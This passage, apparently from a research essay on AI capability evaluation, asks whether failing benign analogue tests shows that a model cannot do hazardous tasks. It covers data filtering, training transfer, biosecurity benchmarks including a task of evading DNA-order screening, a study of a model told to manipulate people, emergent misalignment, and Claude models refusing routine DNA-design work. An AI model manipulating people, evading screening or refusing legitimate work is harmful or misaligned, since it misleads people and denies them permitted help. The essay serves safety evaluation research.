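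A potemkin is a false alarm, since the model passes the easy test and fails the real task. The theory also explains false reassurance, where the model fails the analogue but can still do the hazardous task. A wrong answer on an analogue shows that the model's interpretation differs somewhere from $f^*$, but an attacker only needs the model to be right about the examples the hazardous task involves. In a person, one mistake usually reveals a misunderstanding that spoils many other answers, but if a model's mistakes are scattered, a mistake on the harmless material reveals little about the dangerous material.

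### What people expect a model to be able to do

Evaluators who infer one ability from another rely partly on intuitions they formed by dealing with people. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured such intuitions in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Volunteers estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks. They call the rule people follow in revising their estimates the *human generalization function*.

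For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates. When they did, their revisions followed patterns that a small language model could learn to predict. A wrong answer changed people's minds more often than a right one, with a predicted probability of 0.46 compared with 0.32. People who saw a model fail an easy question tended to conclude that it would fail a harder one, which is the reasoning behind an inability argument.

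To test whether these expectations suit people better than models, Vafa and colleagues ran a small comparison on high-school chemistry and logic puzzles. Volunteers used earlier answers to predict whether later ones would be right, without knowing whether a person or a model had given them. Their predictions were more accurate for people, whether they expected a right answer or a wrong one. When they expected a wrong answer, models answered correctly more often than people did. The human answers came from only 15 people and the questions from two tasks, so the size of the difference is uncertain. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a separate study in which Dreyfuss and Raux found that people projected human ideas of difficulty onto models.

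Vafa and colleagues also report that GPT-4, the most capable model they tested, misled people most when mistakes had serious consequences. This is weaker evidence because the eight models' scores on that measure ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, a spread that sampling error could easily produce, and because the researchers used a program to predict people's beliefs instead of asking people about each model.

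Their hypothetical model, which can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, illustrates an evaluator's problem well. A mathematics teacher who saw it fail at single-variable calculus would wrongly conclude that it could not do multivariable calculus, because students learn single-variable calculus first.

### Weak transfer or broad training

One explanation of the falling scores is that models don't transfer skills based on a problem's structure, so they can use a skill only in the forms that appeared in training. Another is that models transfer no worse than people do, but their training covers so much that nearly every natural task is close to something in it. If so, researchers have to invent tasks to test far transfer.

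Breadth of training explains the models' good results with stories and poor results with symbol alphabets well. It also fits the steady decline in Llama's accuracy as the alphabet became stranger, although weak transfer predicts the same decline. The ProofGrid errors are harder to explain this way, because a simplified version of a standard proof system should be close to what the models have seen. The trouble with passive sentences is also harder to explain. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote proofs in the new notation without apparent loss, and Gemini 3 Flash solved an invented lock faster than people. A model that only reproduced familiar forms should not manage either, although descriptions of the lock puzzle, which dates from 2018, may have been in Gemini 3 Flash's training data.

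The two explanations can both be partly true. As with the algebra and physics students, how well a model transfers a skill may depend on how varied its training examples of that skill were, and testing the finished model alone cannot establish this.

### What this means for the miss rate

Under either explanation, an invented analogue is risky. Textbooks, papers or forum posts may describe the hazardous task or its parts, but not an analogue that evaluators made up last month, with a fictional organism or a new programming language. Evaluators have a good reason to invent one, because a model cannot pass by remembering the answers. But the novelty that guards against such false alarms also makes the test more likely to miss a model that can do the hazardous task.

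The explanations lead to different predictions about analogues built from ordinary material. If breadth of training is what matters, few capable models would fail a test on a harmless organism that thousands of papers describe, because the test should be at least as familiar to them as the hazardous task. If skill stays tied to the form in which the model learned it, a capable model could fail even this test. When the hazardous task is the less familiar one, as with a weapon that nobody has described in writing, failure on the well-known analogue is stronger evidence that the model can't do the hazardous task.

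If the four models' minimum miss rates on the letter strings, from 32% to 77%, applied to a whole test, a failure would lower the invented 20% chance that a model is capable only to between 8% and 18%. Those models are old, and the figures come from single puzzles, so they are a warning rather than an estimate for current systems. Gemini's results in the lock puzzle would imply a minimum miss rate of zero for the change from text to pictures.

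An evaluator can measure how much the disguise lowers the performance of the model under test instead of borrowing a figure. She could take a harmless, well-documented procedure, disguise it in the same way as the hazardous one, such as by replacing the organism and renaming the materials, and give the model both the original and disguised versions. A large drop would show that the disguise causes misses. She could also let the model solve an easy case in the new form before the real test, since Gemini and DeepSeek used the earlier room only after their first success. She could mark the plan separately from the notation, as the ProofGrid checker does. The measured drop would still be a minimum, and a fair guide only if the model had encountered the harmless procedure about as often, and in as many settings, as the hazardous one.

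## Experiments that change what a model was trained on

To find out which parts of a model's training gave it an ability, researchers can change the training and see which other abilities change with it. Tests of the finished model cannot show this. The closest human counterparts to these experiments are the training trials, such as those of brain training and the reading programme.

### Leaving hazardous text out

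A language model acquires most of its knowledge in *pretraining*, when it learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to dangerous biology from such a collection and trained models on what remained. They used another AI model to extract 6,178 technical terms from 24,453 scientific papers that experts had linked to hazardous knowledge. Their strong filter deleted every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main collection and 9% of a smaller, more scientific one used in the last stage of training. The list was imprecise, since it included terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". In a weaker version of the filter, a second program checked the flagged documents in the last stage and restored those it classified as harmless.

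The models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. All of them trained on the same amount of text. The hazardous-biology questions came from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Each had four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%.

| Test | All text | Strong filter | Gentler filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
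| Hazardous biology, options not shown together | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Everyday physical reasoning | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| Guessing the last word of a passage | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| Choosing a plausible next event | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

When the models had to judge each answer separately, filtering removed nearly all of their advantage over guessing. When they could compare the options, they kept at least half of it. Part of the remaining advantage may be test-taking skill. In the original set of questions, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and three other models answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those 405 from the version with options shown, but subtler clues may remain. They also checked whether the filtered models were just less used to multiple-choice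 tests. About 99,000 practice questions raised the scores of a filtered and an unfiltered model by 2 points each, so the gap stayed the same.

The general scores barely moved, except that the gentler filter raised the score for guessing a passage's last word by 7 points. Leaving out biology should not do that, so the rise could come from ordinary variation between training runs or from the documents that replaced the deleted ones. Either way, the table cannot rule out a small loss of general ability, such as the 1.7 points that the model with the strong filter lost in general knowledge.

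*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from the AI developer Anthropic, describes a similar experiment that bears more directly on ordinary science. The researchers used a small classifier, a program that sorts documents into categories, to find and remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which is a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on ordinary chemistry and biology, code, mathematics and prose did not fall significantly. When the researchers made the filter remove more text, scores on ordinary chemistry and biology fell the most. The two kinds of knowledge are therefore closely related, but a careful filter can remove some of the hazardous kind without noticeably harming the other.

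Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, separated two subjects more sharply. They could not train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping biology. Their filter deleted medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and only slightly lower than an unfiltered model on biology. It predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

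In these experiments, a benign test score overstates the danger of a filtered model. An evaluator who saw only the ordinary chemistry and biology scores of Chen and colleagues' two models would rate them equally dangerous, although one knew less about weapons. Developers already release filtered models, so this false alarm could occur in practice. OpenAI said it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of a model it released for anyone to download (Fortune, 2025). According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2 left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of its training data. The developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins.

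Filtering works best when a small part of the training text supplies the unwanted knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives virology papers as an example of data that contribute disproportionately to dangerous abilities. Hacking is harder to isolate, because people attack and defend computers with much the same skills. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities this closely connected. If it cannot, harmless security tests should predict hazardous ability better than harmless biology tests do, because a model's harmless and hazardous security skills would increase or decrease together.

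A model that lacks hazardous knowledge may still be able to use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the abstract of a particular paper. Their models trained on filtered data did well when given the abstract. A low score on a closed-book test is therefore weak evidence about what a model could do for someone who already has the relevant documents.

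### Practising one family of problems

Researchers can also train a finished model further on one kind of problem. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts each problem many times, a program marks the attempts, and training makes successful kinds of answer more likely. For *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 100 programs that generate and mark problems in families such as algebra, logic and games. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, each on one family.

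To measure transfer within a family, they trained a copy on some of the family's tasks and tested it on another task from the same family. To measure transfer across families, they tested each copy on families it had not trained on. The table gives all five within-family results and a selection of the 16 cross-family results.

| Practised | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | New algebra task | 5.0% | 16.7% |
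| Algorithms | New algorithm task | 52.3% | 59.7% |
| Arithmetic | New arithmetic task | 89.7% | 96.0% |
| Cognition (pattern puzzles) | New cognition task | 40.3% | 42.3% |
| Games | New game | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% |
| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8% | 45.6% |
| Logic | Cognition | 11.6% | 24.9% |
| Logic | Games | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Algebra | ARC (abstract grid puzzles) | 6.5% | 4.2% |

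Thirteen of the 16 scores across families rose, some by more than 20 points, and the other three fell by at most 2.3. The largest gains across families exceed every gain within one, but this does not mean that skills transferred better across families than within them, because the two experiments used different test problems. The starting scores show this difference, with algebra at 5.0% in one experiment and 23.8% in the other. The tests within families had only 50 problems, so the gain in cognition was one extra correct answer.

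Some of the gain that Stojanovski and colleagues see as strong evidence of transferable reasoning may come from better formatting, because the training also rewarded the model for laying out its answers correctly. The table counts only correct answers, but learning the layout could still raise scores in every family if the marking program had previously been unable to read the model's answers. This could especially explain the gain in geometry, where the score started below 1%. On outside tests, where layout should matter less, practice on algebra, arithmetic and geometry raised the model's score on one set of competition-style problems from 48.5% to 58.2%, and on school word problems by 0.5 points, which is within the margin of error. A similar-sized model from another developer gained only 1.1 points on the competition-style problems and 0.5 on the word problems.

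Training in one subject can have opposite effects on different models' performance in other subjects. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model, each with 12 to 14 billion parameters, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many tests in other subjects one model's score rose while the other's fell. The researchers conclude that success in the practised subject does not reliably predict how performance changes in others.

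They suggest that reinforcement learning mainly changes which strategies a model chooses. They compared the Qwen model's answers to 240 questions before and after training, with 16 attempts at each. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, though 13% of the later answers used a strategy absent from the earlier 16. In their theory, training on some problems leaves a favoured set of strategies, $S$, for a new problem. If $M$ is the set of strategies that would solve it, and $\pi_0$ gives the probabilities with which the untrained model chose each strategy, the trained model picks a working strategy with probability

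$$\frac{\pi_0(S \cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}.$$

Suppose the untrained model calculates directly half the time, searches through cases 30% of the time and works backwards 20% of the time, and only searching solves the new problem. Training that favours searching and working backwards raises the probability of success from 30% to 0.3/0.5 = 60%, while training that favours direct calculation and working backwards lowers it to zero. The model could become equally good at the practised problems in both cases. These figures assume a simplified model that is trained to its limit and executes every strategy perfectly, so real changes should be less extreme.

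The measured effect of training can also depend on how many attempts the model gets. On a puzzle called BoxNet, mathematics training lowered the share of problems that the Gemma model solved at the first attempt but raised the share it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On mathematics problems the opposite was more common. An evaluator who records a single attempt could therefore see a model's score fall even though an attacker who can try many times would solve more problems with it.

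Other studies find that transfer depends on direction. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), training on mathematics helped in all three other subjects, but training on database queries made a model worse at mathematics. Algebra and physics students showed a similar asymmetry. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), practice on puzzles often helped with mathematics but had inconsistent effects on programming.

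The gains can also be broad in larger models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to predict how a computer's command line responds to instructions. Its score rose by 14.2 points on that task and by 5.0 to 11.8 points on the same task for three other kinds of system. The gains on the other three appeared within the first ten training steps. The paper interprets this as general knowledge of how such systems behave, but gains that quick may come more from the model learning what kind of answer the task required.

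Training helped least when the new task required steps the model had not practised, as the theory of identical elements would predict. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model that learned to write simulations of bouncing objects could handle harder versions and combine skills it had learned separately, but its success stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), practice on basic skills brought small gains on harder tasks that needed new skills, while training directly on those tasks brought much larger gains.

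### How far a gain extends from the practised problem

In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 64 programming problems and tested it on versions that shared less and less with the originals. This way of measuring distance suits the problem of analogues. One group of models learned by imitating worked solutions and the other by reinforcement learning. To make the comparison fair, the researchers compared the groups at the point in training where each solved about 70% of the practised problems.

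| Test problem | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The practised problem | 26% | 69% | 71% |
| The same problem in another programming language | 24% | 44% | 63% |
| A new story with the same solution | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| A different problem of the same type | 24% | 18% | 32% |
| A recent problem chosen without regard to type | 22% | 20% | 34% |

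The test in the third row is the closest to a harmless analogue, since it changes the problems' surface features and keeps their structure. Imitation raised success on the practised problems by 43 points but did not raise it on the same problems retold with a new story. The untrained model did slightly better on the retold problems than on the originals, so the new stories were not harder. If the practised problem stands in for the hazardous task and the retold one for the analogue, the formula from the letter-string experiments gives a miss rate of at least 58% after imitation and at least 39% after reinforcement learning.

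Some of the 69% is probably memorised code, which would not help with a slightly different problem but would still help an attacker who wants exactly that code. The experiment is small, but others have had similar results. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, training a model to build a sorted data structure brought only modest gains on the same task written as a story about patients booking clinic appointments. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on one way of representing a procedure did not reliably carry over to others, even in larger models.

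### Narrow training and broad changes in behaviour

Training on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves in general. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure computer code without warning the user, and the models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this unexpected effect *emergent misalignment*. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions. They found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict which answers would be misaligned.

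This is a change of disposition, since a model can start giving bad advice without learning any new facts. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that filtering has worked less well against toxic behaviour because dispositions and knowledge respond differently to training. In their account, precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so removing them removes the knowledge, whereas a tendency to be abusive or to comply with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge and can arise from almost anywhere in the training data.

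A change of disposition can still affect a capability test. A model that becomes more willing to cooperate may pass an analogue it used to refuse, and one that becomes careless may fail an analogue it is able to pass. Emergent misalignment is also a reason not to guess the side effects of training from its subject, because few people would have looked for a change in moral advice after training on programming.

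### Identical copies, small models

These experiments avoid several problems that weaken human training trials. Researchers can copy a model exactly, so the trained and untrained versions have the same earlier training. If they built the model, they can also identify all the text it was trained on. Taking a test does not improve a model unless someone trains it on the result, and placebo effects do not arise.

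Controlling what a model is trained on limits the scale of an experiment. O'Brien and colleagues had a computing budget of $476,000, and each of their models took about five days to train on 128 specialised processors. Studies of this kind therefore tend to train few models per condition, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The models are also far smaller than those that worry evaluators. An unfiltered model that scores 43% or 34% on four-option questions has little knowledge of hazardous biology, so the filters removed a little knowledge from models that could not have carried out a dangerous project.

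It is unclear how the results would change with model size. In tests of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better in larger models. But they also note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from stray phrases in English documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* leaves open whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more thorough filtering.

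These experiments also measured a narrow range of outcomes. The filtering experiments tested hazardous knowledge mostly with multiple-choice questions, and the same change in training might affect laboratory skill differently. The reinforcement learning studies measured performance on whole problems, but these were mathematics, puzzles and programs, none of them hazardous.

### When training continues after the test

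A model's failure on an analogue test applies only to the model as tested. If someone later trains it on material close to the hazardous task, it could gain that skill while its score on the analogue stays the same. The filtering experiments illustrate this, because Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model is, in effect, the filtered one with the hazardous documents added. Those documents raised its advantage over guessing on hazardous questions from 5.8 points to 8.7 but did not significantly change its scores on ordinary chemistry and biology. A test of ordinary biology would have missed the difference, just as Zhang and colleagues' retold programming problems would have missed the gains from imitation.

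This can happen without anyone intending it. A drug company might train a model on its own virology research for good reasons, and its managers could learn little about the new version from an old result on a general biology test. The kind of training matters as much as its subject. Broad reinforcement learning is somewhat less worrying because it often raises scores on related tasks too, so an analogue test is more likely to detect the change.

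Developers should therefore repeat the tests after any substantial further training, using analogues close to the new material instead of a broad test chosen earlier for convenience. The same designs can also check an analogue before anyone relies on it. An evaluator could train a copy of the model on a harmless procedure until it reliably succeeds, then test it on a version disguised in the way that the analogue disguises the hazardous task. Since the copy would be known to have the skill, the evaluator could count each failure on the disguised version as a case where the test missed it.

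## Benign test scores compared with hazardous tests and real outcomes

Experiments that change a model's training follow one skill within a single model. More often, evaluators have finished models and many published test scores. Sometimes they also have results from a more dangerous test, from a laboratory or from a real computer network, and can check whether the benign scores would have misled them.

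### One general factor in AI scores

AI models that do well on one *benchmark*, a standard test for comparing models, usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ranked models on many benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same field, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different fields. In its notes on method, Epoch AI gives these last two figures the other way round, but either way a change of subject makes only a modest difference.

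Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second analysis, which found the weighted sum of scores that explains the most variation between models. That sum explained about half of the variation. Every benchmark contributed positively to it and none dominated, so it resembles the general factor that Spearman found in people. But few models have scores on every benchmark, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from similar cases in the data, which may have made the pattern look stronger than it is.

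Krakauer applies the same method to 39 models and 14 benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). He notes that psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean the correlation between abilities, not the number of them. A model that gains many new skills has not necessarily gained one broad ability behind them all.

A correlation of 0.73 between an analogue and a hazardous task would be quite useful to an evaluator. If half of all models passed the analogue and both sets of scores followed the bell curve, about 11% of the models in the top quarter for the hazardous task would fail the analogue. At a correlation of 0.25, the figure Mõttus used for job applicants, 37% would fail it.

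However, the figure is too optimistic for the newest models, because their scores cover a narrower range (range restriction). Epoch AI warns that a benchmark covering models from 2019 to 2025 will correlate with almost any other benchmark covering the same years. If the newest models' scores again have 30% of the full spread, the correlation among them is only about 0.31, and the test would miss about a third of the top quarter.

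Scores on tests of dangerous abilities probably correlate with general capability too. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that many benchmarks presented as measures of safety correlate highly with general capability. It warned that developers could describe ordinary progress as progress in safety. That correlation is not a fault in a test of a dangerous ability, which is supposed to measure capability, but it means the test may add little to what an evaluator already knows from ordinary scores.

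Later results fit this. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI plotted models' scores on public biology tests, some on hazardous knowledge and some on ordinary science. In early 2023 the models were mostly below human experts on both kinds of test. By mid-2025 they had passed the experts on most of the tests and were close to full marks. But the filtering experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that the two kinds of score rise together partly because developers usually train on both kinds of text.

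### Models that depart from the pattern

Epoch AI also found a second, weaker pattern. Relative to their general level, some models were better at tasks where they operate a computer and worse at mathematics and interpreting images. The five models that fitted this pattern best were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that fitted it least were all from OpenAI. The pattern was only borderline significant, but it matches Anthropic's known emphasis on programming.

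Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the large general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs every task, so a developer who improves it improves performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI takes the second pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as somewhat stronger evidence.

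The difference matters for an inability argument because, in a contingent world, a developer could train the hazardous skill alone, and evaluators relying on the old correlation would miss it. A model in a deep world could hardly become good at the hazardous task without also improving on the analogue.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) shows how far a single model can depart from the trend. The lab tested 18 models on several ordinary benchmarks. The table compares scores on a mathematics competition with scores on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require tools.

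| Model | Mathematics competition | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 30.0% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning | 30.0% | 56.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 70.0% | 8.5% |
| o4-mini | 86.7% | 61.2% |

Across all 21 sets of scores (three models appear twice, with and without extended reasoning), the two tests correlate at about 0.55. A straight line fitted to the data predicts 23% on GAIA for both Llama and Claude, and 38% for QwQ. An evaluator who used the mathematics test as an analogue would have rated Claude and Llama equal, although Claude scored more than four times as high on GAIA. Neither test is hazardous, and GAIA scores also depend on the software around the model, but the same kind of error could occur with a hazardous task.

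A correlation among past models does not limit how far a developer can move the next model from that pattern, so evaluators should rely on it least when they know the model's training was unusual.

### Predicting success from what a task demands

Another approach is to describe what each task requires and what each model can do, and then compare the two. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) does this with 18 scales, each running from 0 (not required) to 5 or more. Eleven cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how much work a single answer takes, both of which make a question harder without demanding more skill.

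In one example, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is out of the room, and the solver has to say where Sally will look for it. This question might rate 4 on the scale for understanding other minds and 0 on the scale for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with people's.

Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 models. They define a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. They would predict that the model fails and attribute the failure to the second scale, where its ability is 2 but the question demands 4.

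For finer predictions, the researchers trained a separate program for each model on that model's right and wrong answers. Each program's only inputs were the ratings and an estimate of how hard the answer was to guess. The researchers measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the program assigns a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one the model got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

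An evaluator making an inability argument needs to predict failure without wrongly predicting it on many tasks the model can do. The last column of the table estimates how many of a model's failures the program could identify if it wrongly predicted failure on only 5% of the questions the model got right. The estimate assumes that the program's predictions for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

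| Questions to predict | AUROC | Failures identified |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks used to train the program | 0.84 | 41% |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 34% |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 24% |

Zhou and colleagues' method beat its rivals on unfamiliar material. On new tasks, a rival program that used the wording of the questions scored 0.74, and a language model trained to predict success scored 0.79. A benchmark average can't distinguish one question from another, so it scores 0.5. But even Zhou and colleagues' method could safely predict only about a quarter of a model's failures on a new benchmark. Its accuracy also fell more for models trained to reason at length (by 0.05 to 0.11) than for the others (by 0.01 to 0.06). The researchers attributed the decline to gaps in their data, including a shortage of very hard questions.

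The approach can still distinguish a task that demands too much from one that demands too little, unlike the symmetric similarity score of Vaccaro and colleagues. It also shows that failing an analogue means at least one ability fell short. If the hazardous task does not need that ability, the failure is no reassurance.

However, Zhou and colleagues rated short questions, and they acknowledge that few of their benchmarks required a model to act over many steps and adapt. Someone could rate the steps of making a weapon on the same scales, but no one could safely check the resulting predictions.

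### Benign and dual-use biology tasks for the same models

Evaluators can partly make such a check with tasks that are closer to the danger but that a computer can mark. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, mostly at the biological security organisation SecureBio, gave eight models three tasks. Two are routine in molecular biology: designing pieces of DNA that a standard method can join together, and writing code that makes a laboratory robot do the joining. The third, getting DNA past the checks that suppliers use to catch dangerous orders, is *dual-use*, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful applications. Four models refused all or nearly all of the third task. The table gives the average scores of the other four, where 1 is perfect.

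| Solver | Designing DNA pieces | Programming the robot | Getting past the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Human experts | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

No model did better on the dual-use task than on either routine one. An argument that a model can't do a dangerous task depends on this pattern, because the harmless analogue should be no harder than the task it stands in for. Designing DNA pieces is also part of the dual-use task, so it is close to the ideal analogue, which is an easy test of a step the dangerous task requires.

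The routine scores ranked the models poorly, though. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best of the four at designing DNA pieces and the worst at getting past the checks. Scores on the robot task came closer to the right order, but with only four models, either result could be due to chance. More importantly, none of the models did badly on the routine tasks, so these results can't be used to estimate the miss rate.

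Liu and colleagues think the models did worse on the third task because nobody has published a method for it, whereas the other two are thoroughly documented. If so, a model's score on well-documented tasks will overstate its ability at tasks that require a new idea. The score may also understate the ability of a model trained on private material about the dangerous task.

Refusals complicated the comparison. The researchers had worded the third task to hide its purpose, but the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models recognised the purpose and refused. Three Claude models also refused more than half of the attempts to design DNA pieces, a skill with many legitimate uses. Liu and colleagues left refused attempts out of the averages. Counting them as zeros would have made models that were among the strongest on the other tasks appear completely unable to do the tasks they refused.

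The human scores are probably too low. All the experts had a doctorate or similar experience in biology and at least two years of programming, but some made coding errors. For two of the tasks, they would normally have used dedicated design software or worked by hand. The claim that every model beat the typical expert is therefore based partly on scores from experts who were not using their usual methods.

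The researchers also tested whether the robot task predicted success in a real laboratory. They gave o4-mini, an OpenAI model, photographs of the robot and the instructions for a commercial kit. A human assistant ran the model's code and passed back any error messages. All three attempts produced the correct DNA. Three successes don't establish a high success rate, since a method that works only 37% of the time would succeed in all three attempts about 5% of the time.

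The laboratory runs went better than the simulated ones. Liu and colleagues suggest this was because the model did not always check its own work in the simulation, whereas in the laboratory someone kept running the code and returning the errors until it worked. The harmless computer test therefore probably understated what the model could do with a patient assistant, and an attacker could provide the same help. This is a small but direct example of underestimation, the error that worries evaluators most.

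### Manipulation in finance, politics and health

Unlike most fields, biology divides naturally into routine and dangerous work. For manipulation, the closest equivalent is to test the same model in several areas of life. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, did this with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

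Each participant gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some then discussed it with the model, which had instructions to push them towards one side. In some of these conversations, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear. The rest read cards that argued for one side. Everyone then gave an opinion again and decided whether to act on it, for example by giving up part of a bonus payment. It would be unethical to do people real harm, so the funds, supplements and charities were fictitious, which makes these tests analogues too.

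The model was most effective in finance, less so in public policy and least effective in health. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that none of the three areas was "highly predictive" of the others. In health, people who talked to the model without the extra instruction to manipulate were less likely to strengthen their view than people who read the cards. An evaluator who tested only health advice could have concluded that the model was a weak persuader and missed its success with investments.

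Part of the difference may come from the comparison group. The health cards presented their arguments as reviews from focus groups and worked unusually well. If cards change 40% of minds in one area and 20% in another, a model that changes 40% in both will show no advantage over the cards in the first area and a 20-point advantage in the second. The model also behaved differently on health topics, perhaps because of its built-in health safeguards, and participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable.

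The study used only one model, so it can't show whether models that are better at persuading investors are also better at persuading patients. Finding that out would require repeating the experiment with many models. The study does show that one model's success rate in one area is a poor estimate of its success rate in another.

Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy conversations, the researchers found manipulative techniques in 30.3% of the model's replies when it had been told to use them and in 8.8% when it had not, yet the outcomes of those conversations did not differ significantly between the two groups. Counting manipulative techniques is much cheaper than recruiting thousands of people, but it would have been a misleading analogue for changing minds.

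### From written tests to the laboratory

The trial by Hong and colleagues allows a comparison between AI models' written test scores and what people achieved by hand. The researchers chose models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI because they did well on biology benchmarks, including tests of laboratory procedure, and used them without the usual safety filters. If strong written scores meant strong practical help, the 77 novices with AI should have done much better than the 76 who had only the internet.

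The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group had higher success rates on four of the trial's five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without.

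AI may still have helped. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success about a quarter less likely or more than twice as likely. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

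Partial progress favoured the AI group more clearly. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. That group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Counting only finished projects would have hidden these differences, just as a pass mark can hide that a model came close.

Several things could explain the gap between written scores and results. The benchmarks use questions written by experts in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. For DNA assembly, the models often recommended incorrect sequences and materials. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, and both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource. But people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, so low use is unlikely to be the whole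 explanation.

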